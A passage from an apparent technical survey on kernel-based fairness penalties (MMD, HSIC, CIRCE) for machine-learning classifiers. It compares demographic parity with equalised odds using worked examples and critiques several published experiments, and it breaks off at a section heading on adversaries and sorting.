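A moderate penalty removes both error gaps and lowers accuracy by about one point. A stronger penalty reopens the gaps in B's favour, and at full parity they are larger than with no penalty. Most papers report absolute gaps, which would fall from 16.8 to zero and then rise to 21.5 without showing that a different group was now disadvantaged.

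The turning point follows from the identity. When the groups' error rates differ, subtracting the positive rates gives

difference in positive rates = p_A(T_A − T_B) + (1 − p_A)(F_A − F_B) + (p_A − p_B)(T_B − F_B)

The first two terms are a weighted average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. If training pushes the difference in positive rates below the last term, that average must be negative, so B has a higher true-positive rate, a higher false-positive rate, or both. In the example, the last term is 0.3 × (0.813 − 0.133), or 20.4 points. It is larger when base rates are further apart and when the classifier is better at telling the two classes apart.

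### Why a better dependence measure does not help

Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same identity for whole distributions, with average feature lists in place of rates. It follows that if the MMD between the two groups' scores is zero, then the MMD between the groups within at least one true class is no smaller than

|p_A − p_B| × (MMD between people with positive and negative labels in group B)

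A characteristic kernel does not avoid this problem. It detects every difference between the groups' marginal score distributions, so driving its penalty to zero guarantees that the groups' score distributions differ within at least one class, unless the scores carry no information about the label.

For yes-or-no decisions, they derive a limit on how informative the classifier can be in each group:

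|T − F| ≤ (parity gap + larger of the two error gaps) / |p_A − p_B|

With base rates of 60% and 30%, if a classifier has T − F = 0.6, its parity gap and the larger of its two error-rate gaps must add up to at least 18 points. Its designer can choose how to divide the 18 points between them, but can lower this minimum only by making the classifier less informative. For instance, giving a random half of all people the same fixed decision would halve the parity gap in the second row of the last table to 10.2 points and keep the error rates equal across groups, but it would also halve T − F, from 0.68 to 0.34.

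Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three methods for learning fair features on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. One of the methods uses an MMD penalty. Most of the resulting classifiers fell well below the limit, so they lost more predictive power than the identity required.

### Experiments in which the gap widened

In the experiments in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later published as *Fairness via Independence*, marginal penalties widened the equal opportunity gap in some cases and narrowed it in others. Their HSIC penalty acts on the predictions and their MMD penalty on a hidden layer, and neither uses the true label. They trained networks with three hidden layers on Adult, COMPAS and two census tasks, and a larger image network on CelebA. For each method, they chose the penalty weight by cross-validation and averaged the results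 over ten random splits of the data.

Each cell below gives the demographic parity gap and then the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | MMD | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.52; 8.43 | 2.47; 17.53 | 2.66; 18.47 |
| Adult, race | 13.47; 9.25 | 2.58; 3.33 | 7.90; 2.11 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.22; 11.41 | 3.09; 3.15 | 1.84; 2.60 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.24; 19.44 | 4.42; 5.60 | 2.21; 2.72 |
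| ACS Income, sex | 10.26; 2.13 | 2.45; 4.91 | 1.54; 4.95 |
| ACS Income, race | 10.06; 7.42 | 1.45; 4.01 | 1.04; 2.77 |
| CelebA, sex | 51.66; 35.67 | 1.39; 5.89 | 2.24; 3.83 |

Both penalties cut the parity gap in every case, but they doubled the equal opportunity gap on Adult by sex and more than doubled it on ACS Income by sex. The increase on Adult is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3.2 points without a penalty and less than 1.4 with one. The increase on ACS Income is less certain, because the unpenalised gap of 2.13 had a standard deviation of 3.64.

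Two other marginal penalties widened the gap in the same two cases. Penalising the difference in average scores raised it to 20.15 points on Adult and 5.37 on ACS Income, and the Prejudice Remover raised it to 12.45 and 4.54. Distance covariance, which Liu and colleagues tested only on Adult by sex, raised it to 12.41. An HGR penalty lowered it slightly, to 6.82, but accuracy fell from 85.6% to 80.1%.

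### Why the direction depends on the dataset

The turning point explains much of this pattern. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives base rates on Adult of 31.0% and 11.3% for the two sexes, a difference of about 20 points. A network that finds 60% of high earners and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else has T − F = 0.5, and its accuracy of about 83% is close to that of the penalised networks here. Its turning point is a parity gap of about 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. The MMD and HSIC penalties pushed the gap below 3 points, well below the turning point.

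The true positive rate, the false positive rate or both must have become higher for women than for men, although the published gaps are absolute values and do not show the direction. If both rates had stayed at least as high for men as for women, a parity gap of 2.66 points would have limited T − F to 0.14 in each group. Accuracy could then not have exceeded 79%, but the HSIC network reached 82.9%.

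Base rates on Adult differ less by race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues compare white people with Black people, and Ding and colleagues report that about 12% of Black people earn more than the cut-off. That difference of about 13 points puts the turning point near 7. HSIC reduced the parity gap to 7.90, with an equal opportunity gap of only 2.11. MMD reduced the parity gap further, to 2.58, and had a slightly larger equal opportunity gap of 3.33.

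COMPAS has a low turning point mainly because reoffending is hard to predict. In ProPublica's counts, the base rates of Black and white defendants differ by 12 points and T − F is below 0.3 in both groups, so the turning point is below 4 points. Liu and colleagues compare white defendants with all others, which probably makes the difference in base rates even smaller. A penalty can therefore remove most of the parity gap before the error gaps reverse. COMPAS by race also starts with an equal opportunity gap of 19.44 points, which leaves much more room for improvement.

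The different starting gaps seem to explain why, on ACS Income, HSIC widened the gap by sex but narrowed the gap by race. The gap by sex went from 2.13 to 4.95 points, which is a shift of about 7 points if it reversed direction. The gap by race started at 7.42 points and shifted by between 5 and 10, depending on whether it reversed too. The two shifts may have been similar, but the gap by race was larger to begin with and could narrow more before reversing. The published tables do not give base rates by group for this dataset, so we cannot check the turning points.

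On CelebA, the gaps for both criteria shrank partly because the network's predictions became much less informative. Accuracy fell from 78% to about 63% on a task where guessing gives about 51%. With classes this balanced, T − F is close to 2 × accuracy − 1, so it fell from about 0.56 to about 0.25.

### Whether the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is an exception

Liu and colleagues report that their own penalty, based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between the groups' score distributions, avoids the problem. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, it cut the parity gap to 2.42 points and the equal opportunity gap from 8.43 to 2.27 points. Accuracy was 83.3%.

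This would be surprising, because the penalty is also marginal. Unlike a penalty computed within each true class, it contains nothing that directly favours equal true positive rates. The result is not impossible, since the 60% row of the first table also combines parity with equal true positive rates. But the false positive rates must then differ. If both groups have positive rate r and true positive rate T, the identity gives

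gap in false positive rates = (T − r) × | 1/(1 − p_A) − 1/(1 − p_B) |

If two groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, and a classifier has a positive rate (r) of 45% and a true positive rate (T) of 70% in both, the false positive rates are 7.5% and 34.3%, a gap of 27 points. The gap disappears only if T = r, which again makes the predictions independent of the true label within each group.

The same reasoning applies to the Adult result, allowing for the small gaps that remained. If the network found about 60% of high earners, women's false positive rate must have exceeded men's by about 9 percentage points. The difference is at least 5 points for any combination of rates that fits the reported gaps and accuracy. So the penalty may have achieved equal opportunity, but it did not achieve equalised odds.

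The paper does not report false positive rates. The closest measures in its supplementary results are the differences between men's and women's average scores within each true class.

| Penalty, Adult by sex | Equal opportunity gap | Average-score gap, high earners | Average-score gap, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 20.15 | 11.25 | 5.15 |
| MMD | 17.53 | 18.32 | 3.49 |
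| HSIC | 18.47 | 16.47 | 4.04 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.45 | 21.45 | 3.46 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 2.27 | 15.25 | 3.18 |

The last column doesn't show whether false positive rates differ by 9 points, because average scores can differ by less than thresholded decisions do. In the middle column, the average scores of high-earning men and women still differ by 15 points under the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, almost as much as under HSIC. Their score distributions therefore remain far apart, although the paper states that the penalty aligns them. The equal opportunity gap may be small only near a threshold of 0.5.

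The supplementary results also fit poorly with the main ones. For the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, they give a ratio of 97.75% between the two sexes' positive rates. Taken literally, that ratio and a parity gap of 2.42 points would require a positive rate above 100%, whereas a plausible rate on Adult is nearer 20%. Averaging over runs could explain part of the discrepancy.

A test of kernel widths raises further doubts. The paper says in one place that its main experiments use a width of 10 and in another that they use the median distance. In the test, a width of 10 gave a parity gap of 20.27 points and an equal opportunity gap of 5.64, very different from the main result. A penalty with almost no effect would produce gaps like these. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel this wide is nearly flat, and the divergence cannot exceed 0.01 whatever the network predicts.

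In the same test, both gaps were small only at widths of 0.5 and 1, where accuracy fell to 24.8%. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label, so this is the accuracy of a classifier that accepts nearly everyone. T and F are then both close to 100%, and all the gaps disappear, as the derivation predicts. In another test on the same task, the reported accuracy with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 was 84.7%. The paper does not explain the difference.

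Adding a second marginal penalty, based on KL divergence, brought the equal opportunity gap back up to 13.42 points, or 9.33 at half strength. The 73% reduction therefore seems specific to one configuration and is weak evidence that a marginal penalty can reliably protect equal opportunity.

### When the labels are biased

Treating a wider equalised-odds gap as harm assumes that the labels are accurate. If past discrimination shaped them, demographic parity may be the better aim, and a gap in error rates measured against those labels may be a sign that the penalty is working.

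Suppose half the men and half the women in a company could do a senior job well, but managers promoted all of the capable men and only 60% of the capable women. If a network were trained on the promotion records, the base rates in its labels would be 50% for men and 30% for women. A classifier that identified ability perfectly would select half of each sex. Measured against the promotion records, it would have a false positive rate of zero for men and 0.2/0.7 = 29% for women, because every capable woman the managers passed over would count as a false positive. A classifier that reproduced the managers' decisions would have no equalised-odds gap, but it would reject 40% of the capable women.

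This objection applies to the standard datasets to different degrees. ProPublica's labels record arrests, which depend on policing as well as on offending. Whether Adult's income labels are biased depends on how they are used. They may accurately record who earned more than $50,000, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* treats a high income as a decision to advance a job applicant, which makes any pay discrimination in 1994 part of the definition of a good candidate. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice.

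The argument supports parity as a target more strongly than marginal penalties as a way to reach it. A penalty can equalise the rates at which the network selects women and men, but the network still learns from the biased labels which women to rank higher. If the managers had mostly passed over mothers, the network would give capable mothers low scores and could reach parity by selecting less capable women without children.

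We also cannot tell from the data whether the argument applies. The promotion records would have the same base rates if only 30% of the women could do the job and the managers had judged everyone correctly. In that case the 29% false positive rate would be real, and a penalty that enforced parity would have caused it. Choosing between the two criteria therefore requires evidence from outside the dataset about how people got their labels.

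## Penalties conditioned on the true label

A label-conditioned penalty compares the groups' scores only among people with the same true label. It therefore targets equalised odds directly, and a perfect classifier satisfies it regardless of the groups' base rates.

### Splitting the batch by class

At each training step, the program sorts the batch into four cells, one for each combination of group and true class. It measures the distance between the two groups' scores within each class and adds the results. With MMD, this gives

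penalty = MMD²(group 0, group 1 | Y = 0) + MMD²(group 0, group 1 | Y = 1)

Some cells may hold only a few people, which makes the estimate noisy, as a later section explains.

Two examples from the previous section show how a penalty conditioned on the true label differs from a marginal one. Suppose everyone the classifier accepts scores 0.8, everyone it rejects scores 0.2, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 0.2.

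| Example | Marginal MMD² | Label-conditioned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates both 50%; true positive rates 90% and 70%, false positive rates 10% and 30% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Base rates 60% and 30%; perfect classifier | 0.18 | 0 |

The marginal penalty does not penalize the error gaps in the first example, but it does penalize the classifier in the second, which has no error gaps. The label-conditioned penalty penalizes only the first classifier.

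If the penalty is exactly zero and the kernel is characteristic, equalised odds holds at every threshold. Let F(t | s, y) be the share of people in group s with true label y who score t or less. At threshold t, the rate of positive decisions among these people is

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = y) = 1 − F(t | s, y)

Both terms of the penalty are squares, so if the penalty is zero, each term is zero and the two groups have the same score distribution within each class. F(t | 0, y) then equals F(t | 1, y) for every t, so the groups have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and false positive rates (y = 0) at every threshold. The converse also holds, because equal rates at every threshold imply equal cumulative distributions within each class. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) point out in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that the property still holds after any further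 processing of the score, such as sorting people into risk bands.

As with demographic parity, a small positive penalty guarantees little, because within a class one group's scores can still lie just above the threshold and the other's just below it.

Conditioning on the label also changes the effect of increasing λ. In the earlier example of a classifier based on one test result, a strong marginal penalty closed the error gaps and then reopened them. A label-conditioned penalty is zero once the gaps close, so a larger λ does not push the classifier past that point, and the parity gap of 20.4 points remains.

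HSIC can replace MMD within each class, but the weight it gives a small group then depends on that group's share of the class. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 30% and 5%, the second group makes up 14% of people with a positive label. HSIC in the positive class is about a quarter of what it would be with equal shares, so training does less to reduce the gap in true positive rates.

### MinDiff and its use at Google

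Keeping only one of the two terms targets equal opportunity instead of equalised odds. MinDiff, the framework in which Prost and colleagues tested their MMD penalty, compares only people with a negative true label. This suits systems in which a positive decision harms the person, such as COMPAS or a filter that flags comments as abusive. An earlier version, by Beutel and colleagues, penalised the correlation between score and group, also among people with a negative true label. MinDiff needs the sensitive attribute for only part of the training data.

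Prost and colleagues compared the MMD and correlation penalties on Adult, using a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and averaging 20 runs for each penalty weight. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 points. MMD reduced the gap to below 1 point while accuracy stayed above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced it below 2 points, and at the largest weights the network's accuracy fell to 65%.

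They suggest that correlation leaves some bias because it matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores. With two groups, it guarantees only equal means. But this does not explain an accuracy of 65%. About three-quarters of the people in Adult have a negative label, so a classifier that predicted a negative label for everyone would be about 75% accurate and have no gap. The correlation penalty therefore seems to have disrupted training at high weights, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy must be lost to match averages. The paper does not report true positive rates, so we don't know how close either network came to equalised odds.

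The same paper describes two of Google's production systems. One is a classifier whose positive decisions are undesirable for the user, with a threshold set to keep recall fixed. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and still 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty harmed performance on the main task. The paper gives no ratio for the system without a penalty.

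The other system recommends items by predicting which ones a user will click. Given two items, one of which the user clicked, the model is correct if it ranks the clicked item higher. The fairness gap is the difference in this accuracy between pairs whose clicked item belongs to a particular subgroup and other pairs. Prost and colleagues penalised dependence between the difference in the two items' scores and the difference in their subgroup membership. Both differences are the clicked item's value minus the unclicked item's, so the click serves as the true label.

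The correlation penalty cut the total gap by 60%, and MMD then cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. Online tests showed no overall loss of performance. These results are good evidence that the method can work at scale, though the paper gives no margins of error for either system. However, MinDiff can fail in large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

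### Both classes at once: Logits-MMD

In *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*, Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024) apply both terms of the penalty to the logits. With more than two groups, they sum the MMD² of every pair of groups in each class. They train a ResNet-18 image network on CelebA with sex, age (young or not) or both as the sensitive attribute.

Each cell below gives the equalised-odds gap in percentage points, followed by the accuracy. FSCL+ is an earlier method that trains the hidden features by comparing pairs of images. The "normal" penalty also matches logits within each class, but does so by fitting normal distributions to them and comparing these by KL divergence.

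| Label and attribute | No penalty | HSIC baseline | Normal | FSCL+ | Logits-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 23.7; 82.6 | 19.4; 81.7 | 18.6; 82.5 | 6.5; 79.1 | 2.5; 80.8 |
| Attractive, age | 20.7; 79.9 | 16.5; 80.3 | 11.0; 76.4 | 12.4; 79.1 | 11.2; 79.1 |
| Big nose, sex | 21.4; 84.7 | 11.2; 80.8 | 14.2; 80.2 | 4.7; 82.9 | 0.5; 82.4 |
| Big nose, age | 14.4; 85.0 | 10.5; 82.6 | 11.2; 80.0 | 4.8; 84.1 | 0.7; 84.0 |
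| Bags under eyes, sex | 16.8; 84.3 | 12.5; 84.0 | 14.2; 83.5 | 3.0; 83.4 | 2.7; 83.9 |
| Bags under eyes, age | 11.4; 84.4 | 7.4; 84.2 | 7.7; 83.7 | 1.6; 83.5 | 1.3; 84.5 |
| Attractive, sex and age | 26.1; 82.4 | 19.3; 80.1 | 22.3; 81.6 | 17.0; 77.2 | 15.5; 81.5 |

Chung and colleagues define the gap as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, but they computed it with the procedure from the FSCL+ paper, so it is uncertain which convention they used.

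The paper does not show that conditioning on the label explains the difference between 19.4 and 2.5 in the first row. It identifies the HSIC baseline only by citing a 2019 method by Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas, and does not state whether that method's penalty uses the true label. The difference could also come from the dependence measure, the layer it acts on or the tuning.

The comparison with the normal penalty is more informative, because that penalty and Logits-MMD both condition on the label and act on the logits. Logits-MMD had a much smaller gap in five of the seven rows and a moderately smaller one when sex and age were combined. For "attractive" by age, the normal penalty had a slightly smaller gap, 11.0 points against 11.2, but its accuracy was almost 3 points lower. Chung and colleagues argue that real logits need not be normally distributed, so matching normal approximations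 can leave the actual distributions different. A histogram version of the same idea did worse than Logits-MMD in every row.

The advantage over FSCL+ is also uneven. The paper reports an average reduction of 40.6% in the gap, but most of this comes from three rows with reductions of 62%, 89% and 85%. In the other four, the reduction is between 9% and 19%. For bags under eyes it is 0.3 points, and the paper does not report variation between runs.

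The margins on UTKFace are similarly small. When the network predicted age group, Logits-MMD had a gap of 4.8 points by ethnicity and 3.2 by sex, compared with 5.6 and 3.5 for FSCL+. Logits-MMD was 2 points less accurate than FSCL+ when sex was the protected attribute. The test set had 100 images per cell, so misclassifying one image changes that cell's error rate by one point.

Chung and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using data in which cats outnumbered dogs by up to six to one among animals of one colour, with the ratio reversed for the other colour. At the strongest imbalance, Logits-MMD reduced the gap by colour from 3.67 to 1.50 points, while accuracy fell from 97.67% to 97.00%. The test set was balanced, so ignoring colour would have helped both fairness and accuracy. This makes the problem easier than one where base rates really differ.

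### Adding the classes before measuring the distance

Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, propose a statistic that combines the two classes in a different order. Let D₀ be the difference between the two groups' average feature lists among people with a negative label, and D₁ the same difference among people with a positive label. The penalty used so far is ‖D₀‖² + ‖D₁‖². Ni and Huo instead add the differences first and then take the length:

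EOₖ = ‖ (1 − p) D₀ + p D₁ ‖

Here p is the base rate of one group, the reference. EOₖ is the MMD between the groups after reweighting the other group to match this base rate, so it requires one MMD calculation instead of two.

The statistic leads to an inequality between equalised odds and demographic parity. If the other group has base rate p′, then

marginal MMD ≥ | |p − p′| × (MMD between the classes in the other group) − EOₖ |

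This follows from the same identity as Matsui Smola and Smola's result. Suppose the base rates are 60% and 30%, the MMD between the classes is 1 and EOₖ is zero. The marginal MMD is then at least 0.3. Ni and Huo also show that, for a Gaussian kernel, half the marginal MMD is the largest parity gap that any classifier in a certain smooth family can have. So at least one classifier trained on these features would have a parity gap of 15 points or more. These classifiers output a probability and draw the decision at random, so the result does not cover classifiers that use a fixed threshold.

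Opposite differences in the two classes can cancel in EOₖ. In the first row of the opening table, both base rates are 50%. One group's true positive rate is 20 points higher and its false positive rate is 20 points lower, so D₁ = −D₀ and EOₖ is zero despite both gaps. Ni and Huo prove that with equal base rates their statistic equals the marginal MMD, so it must miss whatever a marginal penalty misses. They also state that minimising it in this case enforces both demographic parity and equalised odds, but the example shows that it does not enforce equalised odds. Their proof only shows that EOₖ is at least the difference between (1 − p)‖D₀‖ and p‖D₁‖, which can be zero even when D₀ and D₁ are not.

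Cancellation can also occur when base rates differ. Suppose the reference group has a base rate of 60%, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 40%, while the other group's rates are 30%, 90% and 10%. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 0, but with the other group as the reference it is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 points. Requiring EOₖ to be zero with each group as the reference would rule out cancellation when base rates differ, but not when they are equal.

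Ritov and colleagues note that disparities within segments of a population can "cancel out" under demographic parity, but they consider this rare in practice. It may be less rare for classifiers. A network that is more accurate for one group has a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate for that group, which is the pattern that cancels. Adding two separate MMD² terms avoids the problem with little extra computation.

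Ni and Huo also bound the error of the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated and true values of EOₖ² differ, for every network in a given class at once, by at most

8ν × (1 / share of the smaller group) × √(ln(2/δ) / n) + a term that grows with the complexity of the network class

The constant ν is the largest value of k(z, z), which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and n is the number of people. The bound must hold for all networks at once because training picks the network that makes the estimate small on the training data.

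In practice the bound is loose. With 50,000 people, groups of equal size and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.14, which is more than the MMD² of 0.08 that a 20-point gap produced within each class in the opening table. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, the term rises to 0.69. Reducing it to 0.01 with equal groups would take more than nine million people. The bound also does not address cancellation, since it applies to EOₖ and not to the separate gaps. The paper includes no experiments.

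### Labels that are numbers

When the true label is a number, such as an income or a crime rate, hardly any two people share the same one. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, explain that splitting the data by a variable works only when the variable takes few values. With many values, each part holds too little data, and a continuous variable has no distinct groups to split by. If the label is cut into bands, the penalty can raise the loss even for perfect predictions. For example, if men in the band from $30,000 to $50,000 earn more on average than women in it, perfect predictions also differ by sex within the band.

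Conditional dependence measures estimate how the attribute varies with the label and remove that part, so the label does not have to be split into bands. They build on a 1980 result by the statistician Jean-Jacques Daudin. The result uses residuals, each obtained by taking a function of the attribute and the label and subtracting its average at each value of the label. The prediction is independent of the attribute given the label exactly when no function of the prediction is correlated with any such residual.

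Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, turn this into a penalty called CIRCE (conditional independence regression covariance). If φ, ψ and χ are the kernel features of the prediction A, the label Y and the attribute S, it is

CIRCE = ‖ E[ φ(A) ⊗ ψ(Y) ⊗ (χ(S) − E[χ(S) | Y]) ] ‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every feature in one list by every feature in the next. With Gaussian kernels, CIRCE is zero only if the prediction is independent of the attribute given the label.

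Suppose the attribute is coded 1 for women and 0 for men, and 40% of people with a given income are women. The residual is then 0.6 for each woman and −0.4 for each man. Multiplying each prediction by its residual and averaging over these people gives 0.4 × 0.6 times the difference between women's and men's average predictions at that income. CIRCE weights these differences by every feature of the label, ψ(Y), because otherwise they could cancel across incomes, for example if the model overrated women with low incomes and underrated women with high ones. If the label is also binary, with one indicator feature per class, CIRCE reduces to the sum of the HSIC values within the two classes, each multiplied by the squared share of people in that class.

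For a batch of B people, the estimate is

1/(B(B − 1)) × tr( K_A (K_Y ∘ R) )

K_A and K_Y are the kernel matrices of the predictions and labels, R contains the inner products of the attribute residuals, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Only K_A depends on the network's weights, so the program can estimate E[χ(S) | Y] once, before training, by kernel ridge regression on a separate set of M people.

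Other conditional measures have to repeat some of the regressions on the label in every batch. HSCIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, requires three: one for the attribute, one for the prediction and one for both together. The last two involve the network's output, so the program has to refit them at each step using only the people in the batch. KCI, a kernel test of conditional independence, also regresses the prediction's features on the label. Pogodin and colleagues argue that such small samples make these estimates biased and noisy, and report that CIRCE outperformed earlier methods on their benchmarks.

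However, the regression in CIRCE has its own error. Under favourable conditions, the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B + 1/M^¼, so halving the part due to the regression takes 16 times as many people. If the regression is poor, the residuals still contain information about the label, so the penalty discourages the network from predicting the label well.

CIRCE can act on a hidden layer as well as on the prediction. In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared these two options using an adversarial method instead of a kernel penalty. They generated images with four bright spots and treated the intensity of two of them as the sensitive attribute. A classifier that ignores those two spots can be at most 83% accurate. Balanced accuracy was 94% for an unpenalised network, 87% with conditional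 independence enforced on the output, and 84% with it enforced on the hidden layer. The squared distance correlation between the attribute and the learned features was 0.432, 0.298 and 0.055, respectively.

### Comparing real attributes with resampled ones

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, turn conditional independence into a comparison of two datasets. They give each person a "fair dummy", an artificial attribute drawn from the distribution of the real attribute among people with the same label. If 40% of people with a given income are women, each of them has a 40% chance of getting the dummy value "woman", regardless of their actual sex or the model's prediction. The predictions therefore satisfy equalised odds with respect to the dummies. They satisfy it with respect to the real attributes exactly when the joint distribution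 of prediction, attribute and label is the same with the real attributes as with the dummies.

Any distance between distributions can then serve as the penalty. Romano and colleagues mention MMD as an option but train an adversarial classifier to tell the two datasets apart. They also penalise the difference between the datasets' covariances to stabilise training.

They illustrate the method with simulated data in which 90% of people belong to one group. The outcome depends on one feature in the majority and on another in the minority, but is equally predictable in both. The values below are root mean squared errors.

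| Linear model | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.79 | 5.48 | 2.40 |
| With the equalised-odds penalty | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.40 |

The penalty made errors nearly equal between the two groups, but almost doubled the error for 90% of people. A model that knew each person's group and used separate coefficients could have reached an error of about 1 in both groups, so much of the added error comes from requiring one linear formula for everyone.

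The dummies can also be used to test any trained model for equalised odds, by drawing many sets of them and checking whether the real data stand out. In the simulation, the p-value was 0.001 for ordinary regression and 0.476 with the penalty. A high p-value means the test found no violation, possibly because the sample was too small to detect one. On medical spending data and on Communities and Crime, models without a penalty had low p-values. The resampling method, adversarial debiasing and an HGR penalty all produced p-values spread between 0 and 1, with slightly larger prediction errors.

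Drawing dummy attributes requires estimating how the attribute is distributed at each label, which is difficult for several attributes at once. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) instead shuffles the real attributes among people, keeping each person's attributes together. It gives higher probability to shuffles that produce plausible pairs of attributes and labels. This requires only the distribution of the label given the attributes, which an ordinary regression model or classifier can estimate however many attributes there are.

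Lai and Guan measure the remaining violation with the kernel partial correlation, which compares two conditional distributions of the prediction A by MMD:

ρ² = E[ MMD²(A given S and Y, A given Y) ] / E[ MMD²(the actual value of A, A given Y) ]

The measure is 0 exactly when equalised odds holds, and 1 when the attribute and label together determine the prediction. It is used to evaluate trained models on test data, and the models are trained with an adversary.

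### Whether equalised odds is attainable

A label-conditioned penalty can reach zero only if the model satisfies equalised odds. A model that always makes the same prediction does, because a constant is independent of everything, but it is useless. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) study when a useful model can satisfy equalised odds, given unlimited data. They prove that for regression, there may be no such model if predictions are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output.

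Their simplest case is linear. Suppose a feature X depends on the attribute S, and the outcome Y depends on X:

X = S + noise, Y = X + other noise

If S and both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1, the prediction X − S/2 satisfies equalised odds, because its covariance with S given Y is zero, which for normal variables implies independence. This prediction needs S as an input, and a linear model that receives only X cannot satisfy equalised odds even in this normal case. Tang and Zhang prove that if at most one of the noise terms is normal, then under mild conditions no linear combination of S and X with a nonzero weight on X satisfies equalised odds.

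Tang and Zhang derive a necessary and sufficient condition for deterministic regression in general. Among people with a given label, the model must produce each possible prediction equally often for every value of the attribute. This is easy if the features are independent of the attribute given the label and the model uses only those features. Otherwise the model has to match these frequencies at every label while also predicting well, which Tang and Zhang consider very restrictive. On data where no useful model meets the condition, raising λ cannot bring the penalty to zero without making the predictions useless.

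A similar condition applies to deterministic classification, but it is less restrictive when the features are continuous, because a classifier could in principle use the last decimal places of a feature as random numbers to imitate a randomised classifier. Gradient training is unlikely to find such a solution, which would also raise the same objections as explicit randomisation.

Randomised predictions remove the obstacle. Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, a useful randomised model can always satisfy equalised odds in both regression and classification. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in one group, and 70% and 20% in a second. In the first group, the system could keep the classifier's decision for a random five-sevenths of people and accept a random 45% of the rest. The first group's rates would then match the second's,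 but only because the system would make more mistakes about the better-served group.

Training a classifier to satisfy equalised odds can give higher accuracy than post-processing an existing one, because training can use all the features and not only the finished decisions. Tang and Zhang prove that the best classifier trained under the constraint is at least as accurate as the best one obtained by randomising an existing classifier's yes-or-no decisions. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and unlimited data, and penalised networks have neither. In Tang and Zhang's experiments on real data, post-processing left the smallest equalised-odds violation but did not give the lowest error.

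One regression method gives a neural network random noise as an extra input and penalises a kernel measure of conditional dependence. On simulated data with non-normal noise, a test of equalised odds rejected the deterministic network almost every time but often did not reject the randomised one. With 200 training examples, the randomised network passed less often as the test set grew towards 3,000 examples, so randomisation had reduced the violation without eliminating it. On the Communities and Crime dataset, randomisation also improved the test results of a neural network but not of a linear model, because a linear model can only add the noise to its prediction, which leaves the underlying dependence in place.

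With a randomised predictor, two people with identical features can receive different decisions, and group error rates do not measure this. Tang and Zhang regard it as a serious concern in high-stakes settings. They also warn that users may turn the system's output back into a deterministic prediction, which generally will not satisfy equalised odds.

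## Computational cost and estimation from small batches

A kernel penalty compares every pair of people in a batch, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size. Small batches require less computation, but they give noisy and sometimes biased estimates of dependence, especially when one group is rare.

### Full data and batches

With 100,000 training examples, a full kernel matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 GB at four bytes each. A closed-form solution with nonlinear kernels, like the second version of the method by Pérez-Suay and colleagues, also requires solving a system of equations of that size. The number of operations this takes grows with the cube of the number of examples, and here it is on the order of 10¹⁵.

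The largest task in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* has 66,666 training rows, so one kernel matrix would have 4.4 billion entries. Computing it in blocks would save memory but would still require evaluating every pair of rows. With linear kernels, HSIC needs only the covariance of each input with each attribute, so the paper's linear HSIC baseline could use every row without building the matrix.

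Computing the penalty on one batch at a time avoids the full kernel matrix. A batch of 256 needs 65,536 kernel values, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte. A network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units has about 6,500 weights, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per person, or 10 million for the batch. The kernel values take about ten operations each, which adds less than a tenth to that total. For an image network such as ResNet-18, which needs billions of operations per image, the addition is negligible. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* likewise calls the overhead modest at typical batch sizes.

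The penalty can still take up most of the training time when the network is small and the batch is large. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (*Metrizing Fairness*, 2022) trained networks with only 16 hidden units on Adult, using an energy-distance penalty and batches of 2,048. Training took 150 seconds with a penalty on everyone's scores and 30 seconds with an equal opportunity penalty, which compares only high earners. They make up about a quarter of the people and therefore about a sixteenth of the pairs. If the rest of the computation took equally long in both cases, the penalty accounted for about 85% of the 150 seconds.

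### Adversaries, sorting and grids

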